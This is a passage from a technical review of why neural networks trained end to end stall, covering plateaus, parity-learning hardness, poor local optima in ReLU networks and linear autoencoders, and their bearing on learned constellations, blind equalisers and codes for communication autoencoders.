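$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_1} = 2\,(p_1p_2\cdots p_N-1)\;p_2\cdots p_N.$$

If every gain starts at 0.1, this slope is about $-2\times 10^{-(N-1)}$, so each additional gain makes it ten times smaller. At a learning rate of 0.1, training takes about 50 steps to leave the plateau with three gains, 250 with four, 1,700 with five and 12,500 with six. If the other gains already equal 1, a single gain comes within 1% of the solution in about 20 steps. Training the chain is slow because the gains start near a saddle point at zero, and the loss around it becomes flatter as the chain grows. The example has no local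 optimum apart from the solutions, and the gradient is exact.

Glasmachers' modules probably suffer from something similar. A sigmoid has a slope of at most 1/4, and a softmax with ten nearly equal outputs has a slope of about 1/10. An untrained module therefore scales a small change in its input by at most about 1/40, times the effect of its two weight matrices. If each matrix stretches its input by about 2, the result is about 1/10 per module. This rough estimate does not predict training times, because his optimiser, Adadelta, rescales each weight's gradient much as Adam does. Glasmachers gives a similar explanation, that every weight's gradient depends on all the other modules, so no module gets a useful direction until the others work reasonably well. Each module did learn when the others were already trained and frozen.

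### Digits and a planning robot

Glasmachers next placed the same modules after a standard network that recognises handwritten digits. The added modules only needed to pass on its answer.

| Added modules | Result over 10 runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 99.3% of digits correct after a few passes through the data |
| 1 | nearly 99% correct, with much longer training |
| 2 | 3 runs learned to recognise all ten digits |
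| 3 | 1 run did |
| 4 | none learned, and the weights stayed close to their initial values |

With four added modules, the digit network learned nothing even when it started from well-tuned filters, though training left those filters intact.

Some of these failures may have been runs that needed more time. Glasmachers stopped training once the validation error had not improved for 20 passes through the data, so a run on a longer plateau would look like a failed run. With a limit of 10 passes, even stacks with one added module often failed.

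His other experiment has two modules that depend on each other. A robot on a small grid must commit to five moves in advance. One module, the world model, predicts where each action leads and what reward it brings. The other chooses the five actions. In each episode, the action module takes a gradient step on the reward the world model predicts, the robot carries out the plan, and the world model learns from what happened. Only 1,024 plans are possible, and 25 of them reach the goal. Both modules can represent the best solution exactly.

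Joint training succeeded in 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, the robot quickly settled on turning on the spot, which let it avoid the penalties for pits, lasers and waiting but kept it from reaching the goal. Joint training failed almost every time on slightly harder tasks. The world model learned easily from random actions, and the action module learned the best plan from an exact or pre-trained world model. Training the world model first and then the action module therefore solves the task, although Glasmachers notes that random exploration is often inefficient.

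He describes the work as primarily a position paper and the examples as "necessarily somewhat contrived", and he offers no general replacement for end-to-end learning. Training layers greedily, one after another, usually gives worse results because the early layers cannot use the labels. He also argues that training all modules at once might need fewer gradients than training them in turn, because in a general analysis the convergence speed of gradient descent does not depend on the number of parameters. This argument fails if the separate problems are much better conditioned than the joint one.

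### The parity of several lines

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested a task that divides naturally into two parts. Each input consists of $k$ images of $28\times28$ pixels, each showing one straight line of random position, length and angle. A line has the label $+1$ if it slopes upwards and $-1$ if it slopes downwards. The target is the product of the $k$ labels, a parity function that equals $-1$ exactly when the number of downward lines is odd. A small convolutional network gives each image a score, and a second network combines the scores into an answer.

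End-to-end training used only the final product, while decomposed training added a second loss that trained the first network to recognise whether each line sloped up or down. End-to-end training worked with one and two images but failed completely with three or more, even after 20,000 steps. Decomposed training reached a good solution within 2,500 steps for every number of images $k$ tested. The comparison is not quite even, since decomposed training needs extra labels that someone has to provide. But the end-to-end version's failure is still surprising, because it optimised exactly the quantity that the test measured.

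### How little the gradient depends on the target

Their explanation starts with a simpler problem. The input is a string of $d$ random bits, and the target is the parity of an unknown subset of them. There are $2^d$ subsets, and therefore $2^d$ possible targets $h$. Write $p_w(x)$ for the network's output and $g(x)$ for its slopes with respect to the weights. With squared error, the gradient is

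$$\nabla F_h(w) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[p_w(x)\,g(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(x)\,g(x)\big].$$

The first term is the same for every target, so only the second, the correlation between the target and the slopes, can tell the network which subset is the right one. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, like perpendicular axes in space. The squared correlations of $g$ with all of them therefore add up to at most the mean square of $g$, for which $G^2$ is an upper limit. On average over the $2^d$ targets, that leaves

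$$\mathrm{Var}(w) \le \frac{G^2}{2^d}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(w)$ measures how much the gradient at $w$ changes with the target. With 30 bits, $2^d$ is about a billion, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target has a typical size of at most $G/33{,}000$. For almost any weights, the gradient is therefore practically the same whatever the target is. The bound holds for every network architecture, so making the network deeper or wider does not avoid it. In the paper's experiment, at around $d=30$, a network with enough units to represent any parity did no better than guessing.

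For the line images they proved a similar bound under two simplifications, that the pixels are Gaussian and that each label is the sign of a weighted sum of pixels:

$$\mathrm{Var}(w) \le G^2\cdot O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{d}}\right)^{k}.$$

Now $d$ is the number of pixels in an image. For $d=784$, ignoring the unknown constant, the factor after $G^2$ is about 0.09 for one image, 0.017 for two, 0.004 for three and 0.001 for four. The information about the target shrinks exponentially with the number of images $k$, as long as $k$ is small compared with $d$. However, the theorem does not predict that training breaks down at three images rather than five.

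They therefore also measured the gradient signal ratio in the actual experiment. For the last layer of the first network, at the initial weights, they divided the squared size of the average correlation between target and slopes by the variance of that correlation over samples. With three or more images, the ratio was so small that sampling error and floating-point rounding could hide the signal completely.

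Random error in the gradient estimate can also slow training by itself. In a synthetic task, a network divides money among $k$ stocks, one of which is certain to rise while the others move at random. End-to-end training uses the profit of the whole portfolio, while decomposed training uses a label naming the stock that will rise. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that the two methods have the same average gradient, but the end-to-end estimate has about $k$ times the variance early in training. For large $k$, the end-to-end runs could not catch up with the decomposed ones in a reasonable time.

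### One fixed parity, and the choice of starting weights

The $2^d$ argument applies to a target drawn at random from a very large set, so it does not explain why networks also struggle with a single known function, such as the parity of all $d$ bits. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) studied this case in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged), Gaussian starting weights and gradient descent with a little Gaussian noise in each step. A network with $s+1$ hidden units can compute any parity of $s$ bits exactly, but they proved that the correlation between the trained network's output and the target stays below $e^{-s/18}$ unless the number of steps or some other setting is exponentially large in $s$.

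The theorem's constants are large, so with starting weights and update noise of variance 1 and a thousand training steps, its conditions hold only for parities of about 1,700 bits or more. Training fails in experiments at about 30 bits, so the theorem supports this observation but doesn't apply at that size.

The starting weights can decide whether training succeeds. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) shows that a two-layer ReLU network learns the parity of all $d$ bits in a polynomial number of steps if its first-layer weights start at random values of $+1$ and $-1$. With Gaussian starting weights, the same method does no better than guessing. To see why the $\pm1$ start works, write the bits as $\pm1$ too, and suppose the input differs from a unit's weights in $m$ places. The weighted sum is then $d-2m$, and the parity of the input equals the parity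 of the weights times $(-1)^m$. Each hidden unit therefore starts with a number that determines the parity of the input, and the output layer only has to read it off. Random perturbations of size about $1/d$ to the starting weights do no harm, but a large enough perturbation of constant size prevents learning. Abbe and colleagues accordingly treat the $\pm1$ start as a special case. Better initialisation can remove the obstacle entirely, but here it does so because it happens to suit the target.

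### Local optimum or uninformative gradient?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that in the line experiment "the problem is not due to local-minima (or saddle points)". They mention that Gülçehre and Bengio saw a similar failure, also in a task that combines image recognition with a simple logical formula, and attributed it to local minima. Glasmachers suspects that modules often converge to poor local optima because nothing forces them into the roles the designer intended.

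To distinguish a local optimum from an uninformative gradient, one can average the gradient at the point where training stalled, using a batch large enough to make the random error negligible. At a local optimum, the average is zero, no small step lowers the loss, and larger batches do not help. If the gradient is uninformative, the average is nonzero but far smaller than the random error of an ordinary batch, and training resumes with larger batches or many more steps. When the loss is nearly flat, even a very large batch may not distinguish the two cases, and the curvature has to be checked as well.

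Abbe and colleagues define a related quantity, gradient alignment, that can be measured without training. It is the average squared distance, over random starting weights, between the gradient for the real target and the gradient for random labels. They proved that if it is exponentially small in $d$, a network with a linear output layer, trained by noisy gradient descent on a correlation loss, stays exponentially close to guessing for any polynomial number of steps. A designer could estimate the same quantity for a communication autoencoder by comparing the gradient when the receiver's target is the message sent with the gradient when the target is a random message. The theorem covers only two-valued targets, so a small value would suggest but not prove that the autoencoder will fail to train.

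By these criteria, the 2017 experiments probably failed for different reasons. The stack of identity modules has only ten inputs, so computing its exact gradient takes little work, and runs with up to four modules finished. The obstacle there looks like a plateau. In the digit experiment with four added modules, the weights hardly moved, which fits a plateau or an uninformative gradient better than descent into a local optimum. The robot's runs converged quickly to a definite but worse behaviour, so Glasmachers' diagnosis of a local optimum seems right for them. For the line images, the measured ratio supports uninformative gradients, but only at the starting weights, and it does not exclude other obstacles later in training. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using one name for different failures.

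### What intermediate labels and easier examples provide

Later theory has mostly confirmed that a composed task can be hard to learn from final answers even if every step is easy. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, analysed a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Without intermediate supervision, any gradient method of finite precision needs many iterations to learn a parity of $k$ bits. If the loss also covers the intermediate parities, and the network receives the correct earlier results at each step, one gradient update is enough. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) describes the decomposition as a binary tree. For eight bits, the network computes four parities of two bits, combines them into two parities of four bits, and combines those into the answer. The network then learns seven small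 problems, each with its own label, instead of one large problem.

Parity is an extreme case, because flipping any one bit reverses the answer. But *Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (2025) proves a similar gap for much simpler functions, the AND and the OR of a fixed fraction of the input bits. The model learns these functions in one gradient step with intermediate guidance, but end-to-end training of the same model cannot learn them in polynomial time.

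The missing labels do not seem to deprive the learner of much information. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) compares a learner that sees all $M$ binary steps of each solution with one that sees only the result. If $m_{\mathsf{CoT}}(\varepsilon)$ is the number of examples needed for error $\varepsilon$ with all steps visible, then the number needed with only the result satisfies

$$m_{\mathsf{e2e}}(\varepsilon) \le \frac{40M}{\varepsilon}\Big(1+m_{\mathsf{CoT}}(\varepsilon/24)\Big).$$

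The extra factor grows only linearly with the number of steps. But the learner in the proof tries all $2^{nM}$ possible assignments of the hidden steps for $n$ examples, which is infeasible in practice. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) cites a matching result that learning a repeated linear classifier from its final output alone is computationally hard under standard complexity assumptions, even when each single step can be learned efficiently. So the final answers may contain nearly enough information, and the main difficulty is the computation needed to find the solution.

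Easier examples of the same task can replace the labels. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani et al., 2025) studies a task in which a network must apply $k$ permutations given in the input, alternating with $k$ hidden ones that it has to learn. A transformer with $\log_2 k+1$ layers can represent the solution. The paper proves that methods which learn from approximate averages over the data, a standard model of gradient descent, need an amount of data or computation exponential in $k$ if they see only the full problem. If the training data also include versions with 1, 2, 4 and more steps, gradient descent needs only a polynomial amount, whether the examples come in order of difficulty or mixed together.

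A network can also find the stages by itself if the loss includes them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (*Physics of Skill Learning*, 2025) trained one network on 32-bit strings to compute two parities of two bits each and the parity of all four bits. The network mastered the four-bit parity right after the two-bit parities. It took much longer to learn the parity of four unrelated bits when they used that task instead. They also argue that a network with separate parts for separate skills should learn faster, but only if the designer knows the decomposition in advance.

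Supervising the steps also keeps the modules in their intended roles. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) describes a system that writes programs from examples of what they should do. One network proposes subgoals and another writes code for each. With a loss on the subgoals, 75–80% of them were correct during training. Without that loss, the share fell to 2–9% and never recovered, even though the training reward kept rising. The networks had learned to divide the work in an unintended way that solved some of the training tasks. The system solved fewer than 20% of new tasks, though this test used a single training run.

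Some evidence suggests that intermediate labels are not the only reason a chain of modules can do better than a single network. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) compared a chain of specialists with a single network on $(a\cdot b + c\cdot d) \bmod 10$, using 160 training examples for each system and ten random seeds. The chain did better, but giving the single network the intermediate results as extra targets did not stop it from failing. The specialists' advantage was coverage, since each one faces only 100 possible pairs of digits, while the single network faces 10,000 combinations. Even the chain often relied on memorisation. In one run it scored 0.97 on sums that its adding module had seen in training and 0.10 on the others.

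### When joint training wins

Separate training also has a weakness, because a module cannot recover information that an earlier one has discarded. Zhou, Arpit and colleagues compared separate and joint training in *Is Joint Training Better for Deep Auto-Encoders?* (2014), using networks that compress and rebuild images. In the layer-wise version, each layer was trained to rebuild the output of the layer below and then frozen. In the joint version, all layers were trained together to rebuild the original image. For handwritten digits, they estimated how probable the test images were under each learned model, on a logarithmic scale where higher is better. With two layers, the joint version scored 266 and the layer-wise version 204. Adding a third layer raised the joint score to 270 and lowered the layer-wise score to 181.

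In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, joint training had this advantage only with noise added inside the network during training or a penalty on sensitivity to the input. With only a limit on the size of the weights, classifying rotated digits from a three-layer network's features gave a 67% error rate, compared with 15% with noise. Layer-wise training also produced better features for classification on some data sets. A communication autoencoder always has noise in the middle, so it may already get part of the benefit of adding noise.

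Modules trained separately can do as well as modules trained together if the separate objective is right. *Modularizing Deep Learning via Pairwise Learning With Kernels* (2020) found that a two-module network on toy data learned the same first module, as judged on the training data, whether the modules were trained in turn or together. This partly fills the gap that Glasmachers left open, but a toy test with two modules is weak evidence about longer chains.

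Residual (skip) connections most directly address the problem in his stacking experiments. Fleuret's *Residual networks* explains that a block with one only has to learn the difference between its input and its output. The gradient can also pass backwards along the connection without shrinking. *The exploding gradient problem demystified* (2017) argues that the connections also make the network mathematically simpler, and that this may be the main reason for their success. Careful initialisation helps too, but *Conflicting Bundles* notes that very deep networks remain hard to optimise with initialisation alone.

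In Glasmachers' task each module must copy its input, so the difference between the module's input and its correct output is zero. A stack with residual connections and small initial weights would therefore nearly solve the task before any training. The training failure he reported does depend on the architecture, but copying is too easy a task to test whether residual connections are a remedy. No one appears to have published a repeat of his experiments with residual connections or current optimisers, although five modules have only 470 weights and the experiment would take very little computation.

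Large language models are the most prominent success of end-to-end learning. They have many layers with residual connections and billions of weights, and they learn from one loss, the error in predicting the next piece of text. That loss provides a target at every position, so a text that works through a problem also supplies labels for the intermediate steps. Ordinary text also helps by mixing easy and hard examples. Without such help, training becomes difficult again. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reviews many experiments, some of them on language models, in which gradient descent struggled to learn compositions that the network could easily represent. The success of language models therefore shows that deep chains can train jointly, but a single label at the end can still be too little.

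### What carries over to a transmitter and receiver

Like the parity tasks, a communication autoencoder has a single label at the end, the message. But its transmitter can succeed with any set of signals that the receiver can tell apart, whereas only one function is correct in the parity task. The $2^d$ bound therefore does not apply directly.

The difficulty of learning parities by gradient descent may become relevant as messages grow longer. The check bits of a Hamming code are parities of message bits. With a one-hot input, the transmitter looks up its signal and never has to compute them. A one-hot input is impossible at 100 bits, so the network must take the bits themselves and compute parities to produce check bits. If the best codes of that length depend on parities of many bits, gradient descent may have great difficulty finding them.

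Some of the remedies also work differently in communication systems. Residual connections can bypass layers inside the transmitter or the receiver but not the channel, because the receiver has access only to the channel's output. Data coverage is less of a problem for short messages, because a simulated link can generate new messages and new noise at every training step. The designer can take intermediate labels from a known code, for instance by training the receiver on the code first, so that the transmitter starts training with a receiver that can already decode that code.

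## Does training really end in poor local optima?

A high final loss alone does not prove that a run has reached a poor local optimum. Mathematicians have proved that such optima exist in some small neural networks, and engineers have encountered them in signal design and in adaptive receivers since the 1970s. Some other non-convex problems have none.

### Linear autoencoders

A linear autoencoder compresses data into a few numbers with one matrix multiplication and rebuilds the data with another. The subcarrier example, with its two gains, is the smallest case. The gradient of its loss is zero only at the saddle point where both gains are zero and at solutions with zero loss, so every local optimum is global.

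Larger linear autoencoders behave in the same way. Their best solution keeps the principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) proves that with a suitable penalty on the weights, all local minima are global. Without a penalty there are infinitely many equally good solutions, because the decoder can undo any invertible mixing by the encoder, just as a receiver can undo a rotation of the constellation. The network then learns the space that the principal components span but not the individual components, as Kunin, Bloom and colleagues explain in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019).

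Poor local optima can appear when the two matrices are not both free to change. *Complex-Valued Autoencoders* (2011) calls it a misconception that linear networks never have poor local optima, and notes that restricting the connections between layers can create them. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) also finds them in linear autoencoders that use the same weights for compressing and rebuilding.

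Two weights are enough to see how this happens. Let the data vary only in the first of two dimensions, with variance 1. The encoder multiplies the first coordinate by $u_1$ and the second by $u_2$ and adds the results, and the decoder multiplies the sum by $(u_1,u_2)$. The average squared error is

$$L(u_1,u_2) = (1-u_1^2)^2 + u_1^2u_2^2 = 1 - u_1^2\,(2-u_1^2-u_2^2).$$

The best settings are $u_1=\pm1$ and $u_2=0$, with zero loss. If $u_1=0$, the network ignores the data and the loss is 1. Moving $u_1$ slightly away from 0 lowers the loss when $u_2^2<2$ and raises it when $u_2^2>2$, so every point with $u_1=0$ and $u_2^2>2$ is a poor local optimum. A run that starts with large weights can end at one of these points, but starting with small weights avoids this.

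### Small ReLU networks

*Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) studies a network that sums the outputs of $n$ ReLU units. The targets come from a network of the same form with $k$ units, whose weight vectors are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, so the trained network can reach zero loss when $n=k$. The inputs are Gaussian and the loss is the exact average over the input distribution, so there is no sampling error.

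For each network size, they ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts, then used exact arithmetic to prove that the suspicious end points lay next to true local minima. With six units, three runs ended at the same poor optimum. Five of the units are close to their targets, but the sixth points away from its own. The other five compensate by leaning slightly towards the sixth unit's target direction, so any small correction to the sixth unit raises the loss. The loss at this optimum is 0.025, compared with about 1.02 for the best constant output, so the network has learned most of the function.

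Larger networks got stuck far more often, and one additional unit greatly reduced the problem:

| Units in the target | Runs stuck with the same number of units | Runs stuck with one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

In networks of up to 20 units, no run got stuck with two or more additional units. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that adding one or two units turns several infinite families of these poor local optima into saddle points.

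But wider networks still have some poor optima. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, sorted these optima by how many units point away from their targets. For a target with 17 units, they simulated training from 10,000 random starts. Training reached zero loss in 13% of runs for networks with 17 units, 59% with 18 and 99.6% with 19. Adding one unit removed the optima with a single misdirected unit, but some with two or more remained. In a separate comparison of optimisers, plain gradient descent succeeded in 77.5% of runs with 19 units, against 99.5% when the output weights were also trained.

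Widening the student network does not always remove poor local optima. In *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) constructed a target with three units and two inputs for which poor local optima exist at every student width of three or more. They also proved that a linear skip connection, which adds a trainable weighted sum of the inputs to the output, removes such optima if the student has at least as many units as the target, the target's weight vectors lie in one plane, and no output weight is negative.

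The skip connection works because a ReLU function is the sum of an absolute-value function and a linear one, $\max(0,z)=\tfrac12|z|+\tfrac12 z$. Without the connection, the same units have to match both parts of the target at once, and these goals can conflict. The skip connection matches the linear part. This result is about whether poor optima exist, not how often training reaches them.

### How long a saddle point can hold up training

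When width turns a poor optimum into a saddle point, training still has to move away from it. Near the saddle of $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1^2-x_2^2$, a gradient step with step size $\eta=1/4$ halves $x_1$ and multiplies $x_2$ by 1.5. The gains of the strong subcarrier grew by the same factor per step. A single such saddle point delays training only slightly.

A sequence of saddle points can delay gradient descent much longer than a single one. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs a smooth function on which gradient descent passes $d$ saddle points before it reaches a minimum. While it is leaving one saddle, the coordinate along which it will leave the next shrinks towards zero, so each wait is longer than the last by a constant factor. With the step factors above, a first wait of 10 steps would shrink the next coordinate by a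 factor of $2^{10}$ and make the second wait 17 steps. The tenth wait would take about 1,250 steps and the thirtieth more than 50 million.

Adding a small random step near each saddle removes the problem, because the next coordinate then never shrinks below the size of that step. Du and colleagues proved that the number of steps needed becomes polynomial in $d$. Zuo (2020) found in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* that even a function of two variables can cause exponential delay, and concluded that escaping quickly requires randomness.

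Training a communication autoencoder is already random, since each step draws new messages and new channel noise. In the toy system with transmit gain $a$ and receive gain $b$, the average gradient at $a=b=0$ is zero. But for a single message $+1$ with noise $w$, the slope with respect to $b$ is $-w/2$, so the noise moves $b$ away from zero, which gives the transmitter a nonzero gradient. Exponentially long waits therefore seem unlikely in such a system, though ordinary plateaus like the one in the subcarrier example remain.

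### Equivalent optima and worse ones

Two trained systems may differ only by a rotation or in which message is assigned to which signal. Neither change affects the distances between points, so for an AWGN channel one can check for such differences by comparing the sorted lists of all pairwise distances. If two constellations of equal power have different lists, they are not equivalent, and one may be better.

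Relabelling is harmless only if errors are counted in whole messages. Take four points on a circle, each carrying two bits. At high SNR, nearly all errors are between neighbouring points. If neighbouring points always differ in one bit, each such error corrupts one bit. If the labels run 00, 01, 10, 11 around the circle, two of the four neighbouring pairs differ in both bits, and an error corrupts 1.5 bits on average. The BER is therefore 50% higher at the same BLER. Gradient descent could correct the labels only by moving points past each other, and the receiver would confuse them on the way. Cammerer and colleagues note that learned points usually do not form a grid, so a designer who trains on whole messages has to assign the bits afterwards with suboptimal heuristics.

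A learned constellation can also be worse than a standard one because of a constraint the designer chose. O'Shea and Hoydis trained a system to send 4 bits over two channel uses, and it arranged its 16 points evenly around a circle. At low error rates, this constellation needs about 4.2 dB more SNR than 16-QAM because its closest points are nearer each other at the same average power. But the system's normalisation step gives every message the same energy, which forces all the points onto a circle. Training found a rotated version of the best arrangement under that constraint, so the result is not evidence of a poor local optimum.

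### Searching for constellations

Constellation design has poor local optima even without neural networks. Foschini, Gitlin and Weinstein (1974), in *Optimization of Two-Dimensional Signal Constellations in the Presence of Gaussian Noise*, adjusted the points directly by gradient descent. At high SNR, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension, the error rate is roughly proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{8\sigma^2}\right),$$

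where $d$ is the distance between the two closest points. Each step pushes nearby points apart and then shrinks the whole set to meet the power limit. From several random starting arrays, the search ended each time at a locally optimal constellation. The best one with 16 points needed about 0.5 dB less SNR than 16-QAM. Its points lie on a pattern of nearly equilateral triangles, and Foschini and colleagues proved that the best constellations approach such a pattern, spread evenly over a disc, as the number of points grows.

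In *Theoretical Analysis of Deep Neural Networks in Physical Layer Communication* (2022), Liu, Zhao and colleagues repeated this search and compared it with an autoencoder like O'Shea and Hoydis's. The search found many local optima, many of them rotations or other symmetric versions of one another.

| Points and dimensions | Gradient search | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 8 in two | nearly triangular pattern | in one case, a rotation of the same constellation |
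| 16 in two | nearly triangular pattern | a different, nearly triangular pattern |
| 16 in three | 15 points near a sphere, one near its centre | 16 points almost in a plane |

The third row is the clearest failure. Liu and colleagues give no error rates for the two constellations, but the difference can be estimated from the distances between points. Fifteen points on a sphere can be at least 0.90 radii apart. With the remaining point at the centre, the squared minimum distance is 0.87 times the average energy. For the best planar constellation of Foschini and colleagues, the figure is about 0.45. At low error rates, a planar constellation would need roughly 3 dB more SNR, or twice the power.

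If the noise is weak, the planar result that Liu and colleagues call a local optimum is probably not one. Points on a triangular grid can be divided into three groups so that neighbours are always in different groups. Raising one group by a small height $\varepsilon$ and lowering another by $\varepsilon$, with the third left in place, increases the squared distance between neighbours by at least $\varepsilon^2$. The average energy also grows, by about $0.6\,\varepsilon^2$, but shrinking the constellation back to the old power removes less than a third of the gain in distance. An exactly planar triangular arrangement is therefore a saddle point at high SNR, provided the receiver can adapt. The autoencoder may have been on a plateau near this saddle, or it may have trained with so much noise that a flat arrangement gave a lower loss. At an SNR of 0 dB, another of their autoencoders put eight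 points almost on a line.

The autoencoder also took far more computation to train. For 16 points in two dimensions, it has 626 parameters, and Liu and colleagues trained it for a million passes through the messages. The search adjusts 32 coordinates for 1,000 steps. They report that the search had a high probability of finding an optimum, with no such assurance for the autoencoder.

### Why larger networks may not help a transmitter

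The ReLU results suggest that a wider network might cure these failures, but they may not apply to a transmitter. Squared error is convex in a network's outputs, so a network flexible enough to move its outputs in any direction can always lower the loss by moving them towards the target. The loss of a communication system is not convex in the transmitted signals, as Foschini and colleagues' search shows.

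Suppose no small shift of the constellation points lowers the loss, even if an ideal receiver adapts to every shift. Then any transmitter network that produces this constellation, paired with an ideal receiver, is also at a local optimum, because a small change in the transmitter's weights shifts the points only slightly and no receiver network can do better than the ideal one. This is true however many layers or units either network has.

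This narrows the guess by O'Shea and Hoydis that a second transmitter layer turns some poor local optima into saddle points. The extra layer cannot do so for poor constellations that already have an ideal receiver, though it may still change which optimum a random start leads to. A larger receiver may remove optima caused by the receiver's own limits. More channel uses per message can also add directions in which training can escape, like the third dimension above the planar constellation, but they lower the code rate.

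### Receivers that train without known symbols

The telephone equalisers described earlier have a convex loss because the receiver has a copy of the symbols the transmitter sends during training. A blind equaliser has no such copy and relies on a general property of the signal. In Godard's algorithm, this property is the typical magnitude of a symbol. For symbols of $+1$ and $-1$, the algorithm adjusts the equaliser to minimise $\mathbb{E}[(z^2-1)^2]$, where $z$ is the equaliser's output.

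Ding, Kennedy and colleagues (1991), in *Ill-convergence of Godard blind equalizers in data communication systems*, proved that this loss can have poor local optima and confirmed in simulations that the algorithm converges to them. They used a simple channel in which each output depends on the previous one. The effect can be worked out by hand for the channel $y_t = s_t - 0.5\,y_{t-1}$, where $s_t$ is the symbol sent, there is no noise, and the equaliser has two coefficients:

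$$z_t = c_0\,y_t + c_1\,y_{t-1}.$$

With $c_0=1$, $c_1=0.5$, the equaliser recovers every symbol exactly and the loss is zero. The point $c_0=0$, $c_1=0.645$ is also a local minimum, since the gradient is zero and the loss curves upwards in every direction, but the loss there is 0.44. At that point the equaliser only scales and delays the received signal, so interference from other symbols has a third of the power of the wanted symbol, even though the channel is noiseless.

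Adding a third coefficient lets training escape this optimum, because the setting $(0,1,0.5)$ recovers each symbol one step later. But $(0,0,0.645)$ is then a new poor local optimum, and the same thing happens at every finite length. *On the (non)existence of undesirable equilibria of Godard blind equalizers* (Ding, Johnson and Kennedy, 1992) finds more generally that Godard's algorithm always converges to a good setting if the equaliser is infinitely long, but that finite equalisers generally lack this guarantee.

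*On the Convergence of Blind Channel Equalization* proves that the poor local optima caused by an equaliser's finite length affect every blind algorithm. Some algorithms also have poor optima that would remain even if the equaliser were infinitely long. Decision-directed equalisation, in which the receiver treats its own decisions as the correct symbols, is one such algorithm.

A communication autoencoder trains on known messages, so these results do not apply to it directly. They matter for a learned receiver that keeps adapting in service without pilot symbols. They also show that changing the loss can create poor optima in an equaliser that has none when it trains on known symbols.

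### A code with minimum distance 2

Ninkovic and Vukobratovic's (7,4) system is the only case here where the best design, the Hamming code, is known exactly. Their channel flips each symbol independently with probability $p$. Rounding to binary outputs hinders gradient descent because its slope is zero almost everywhere, so Ninkovic and Vukobratovic trained the system in two stages. For the first 95 passes through 100,000 random messages, the transmitter sent continuous values between $-1$ and $1$. For another 55 passes, it rounded them to $\pm1$. During training, $p$ varied between 0.06 and 0.1.

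The best learned code was the Hamming code with the same positions inverted in every codeword. According to the paper, the runs that ended with a minimum distance of 2 performed only marginally worse.

How marginal it is depends on the channel. There are $2^7=128$ possible received words and 16 codewords, so a linear code can correct eight error patterns, counting the case of no error. The Hamming code corrects all seven single flips, and its BLER with maximum likelihood decoding is

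$$P_{\text{Hamming}} = 1-(1-p)^7-7p(1-p)^6.$$

In a linear code with minimum distance 2, at least two different single flips look the same to the receiver, so it can correct at most six of the seven. The best such code uses the remaining place for one pattern of two flips:

$$P_2 = 1-(1-p)^7-6p(1-p)^6-p^2(1-p)^5.$$

However, the learned code does not have to be linear. Flipping one bit in one codeword of the Hamming code also reduces the minimum distance to 2, but the decoder then fails on only 6 of the 112 combinations of a codeword and a single-bit error. The table includes this milder case.

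| Flip probability $p$ | Hamming code | Best linear code with distance 2 | Hamming code with one bit changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.150 | 0.197 | 0.167 |
| 0.06 | 0.062 | 0.101 | 0.076 |
| 0.01 | 0.0020 | 0.0114 | 0.0055 |
| 0.001 | 0.000021 | 0.00101 | 0.00039 |

Within the training range, the linear code with distance 2 makes 1.3 to 1.6 times as many block errors as the Hamming code, and the milder code makes at most about 1.25 times as many. At $p=0.001$, the ratios are about 48 and 19. When $p$ is small, the Hamming code fails mainly on double flips, with a probability of about $21p^2$. The linear code with distance 2 also fails on one of the seven single flips, which has a probability of about $p$. Its error ratio is therefore roughly $1/(21p)$, which grows as the channel improves. A designer who compares runs only at the noise level used in training could easily accept such a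 code.

The weaker codes may not be local optima of the training loss. Rounding could have spoiled a good continuous solution whose values were close to zero. Once the transmitter rounds its output, the gradient no longer reaches its weights, so the last 55 passes presumably train only the receiver and cannot repair the code. Comparing the continuous signals just before rounding in good and bad runs would show whether the damage occurs before or during rounding.

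### How often it happens, and what restarts achieve

Ninkovic and Vukobratovic do not report how many runs ended with distance 2. Liu and colleagues mention only several simulations, and Foschini and colleagues mention only several starting arrays. So the failure rate of communication autoencoders is unknown even for these small cases. Failure rates are available for ReLU networks and for Glasmachers' planning robot.

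If each run succeeds independently with probability $s$, then $r$ runs all fail with probability $(1-s)^r$. This gives the number of restarts needed for a 99% chance of at least one success:

| System | Successful runs | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ReLU units, target with 20 (Safran and Shamir) | 6% | 75 |
| 17 ReLU units, target with 17 (Huang and colleagues) | 13% | 33 |
| Planning robot (Glasmachers) | 47% | 8 |
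| 18 ReLU units, target with 17 (Huang and colleagues) | 59% | 6 |
| 19 ReLU units, target with 17 (Huang and colleagues) | 99.6% | 1 |

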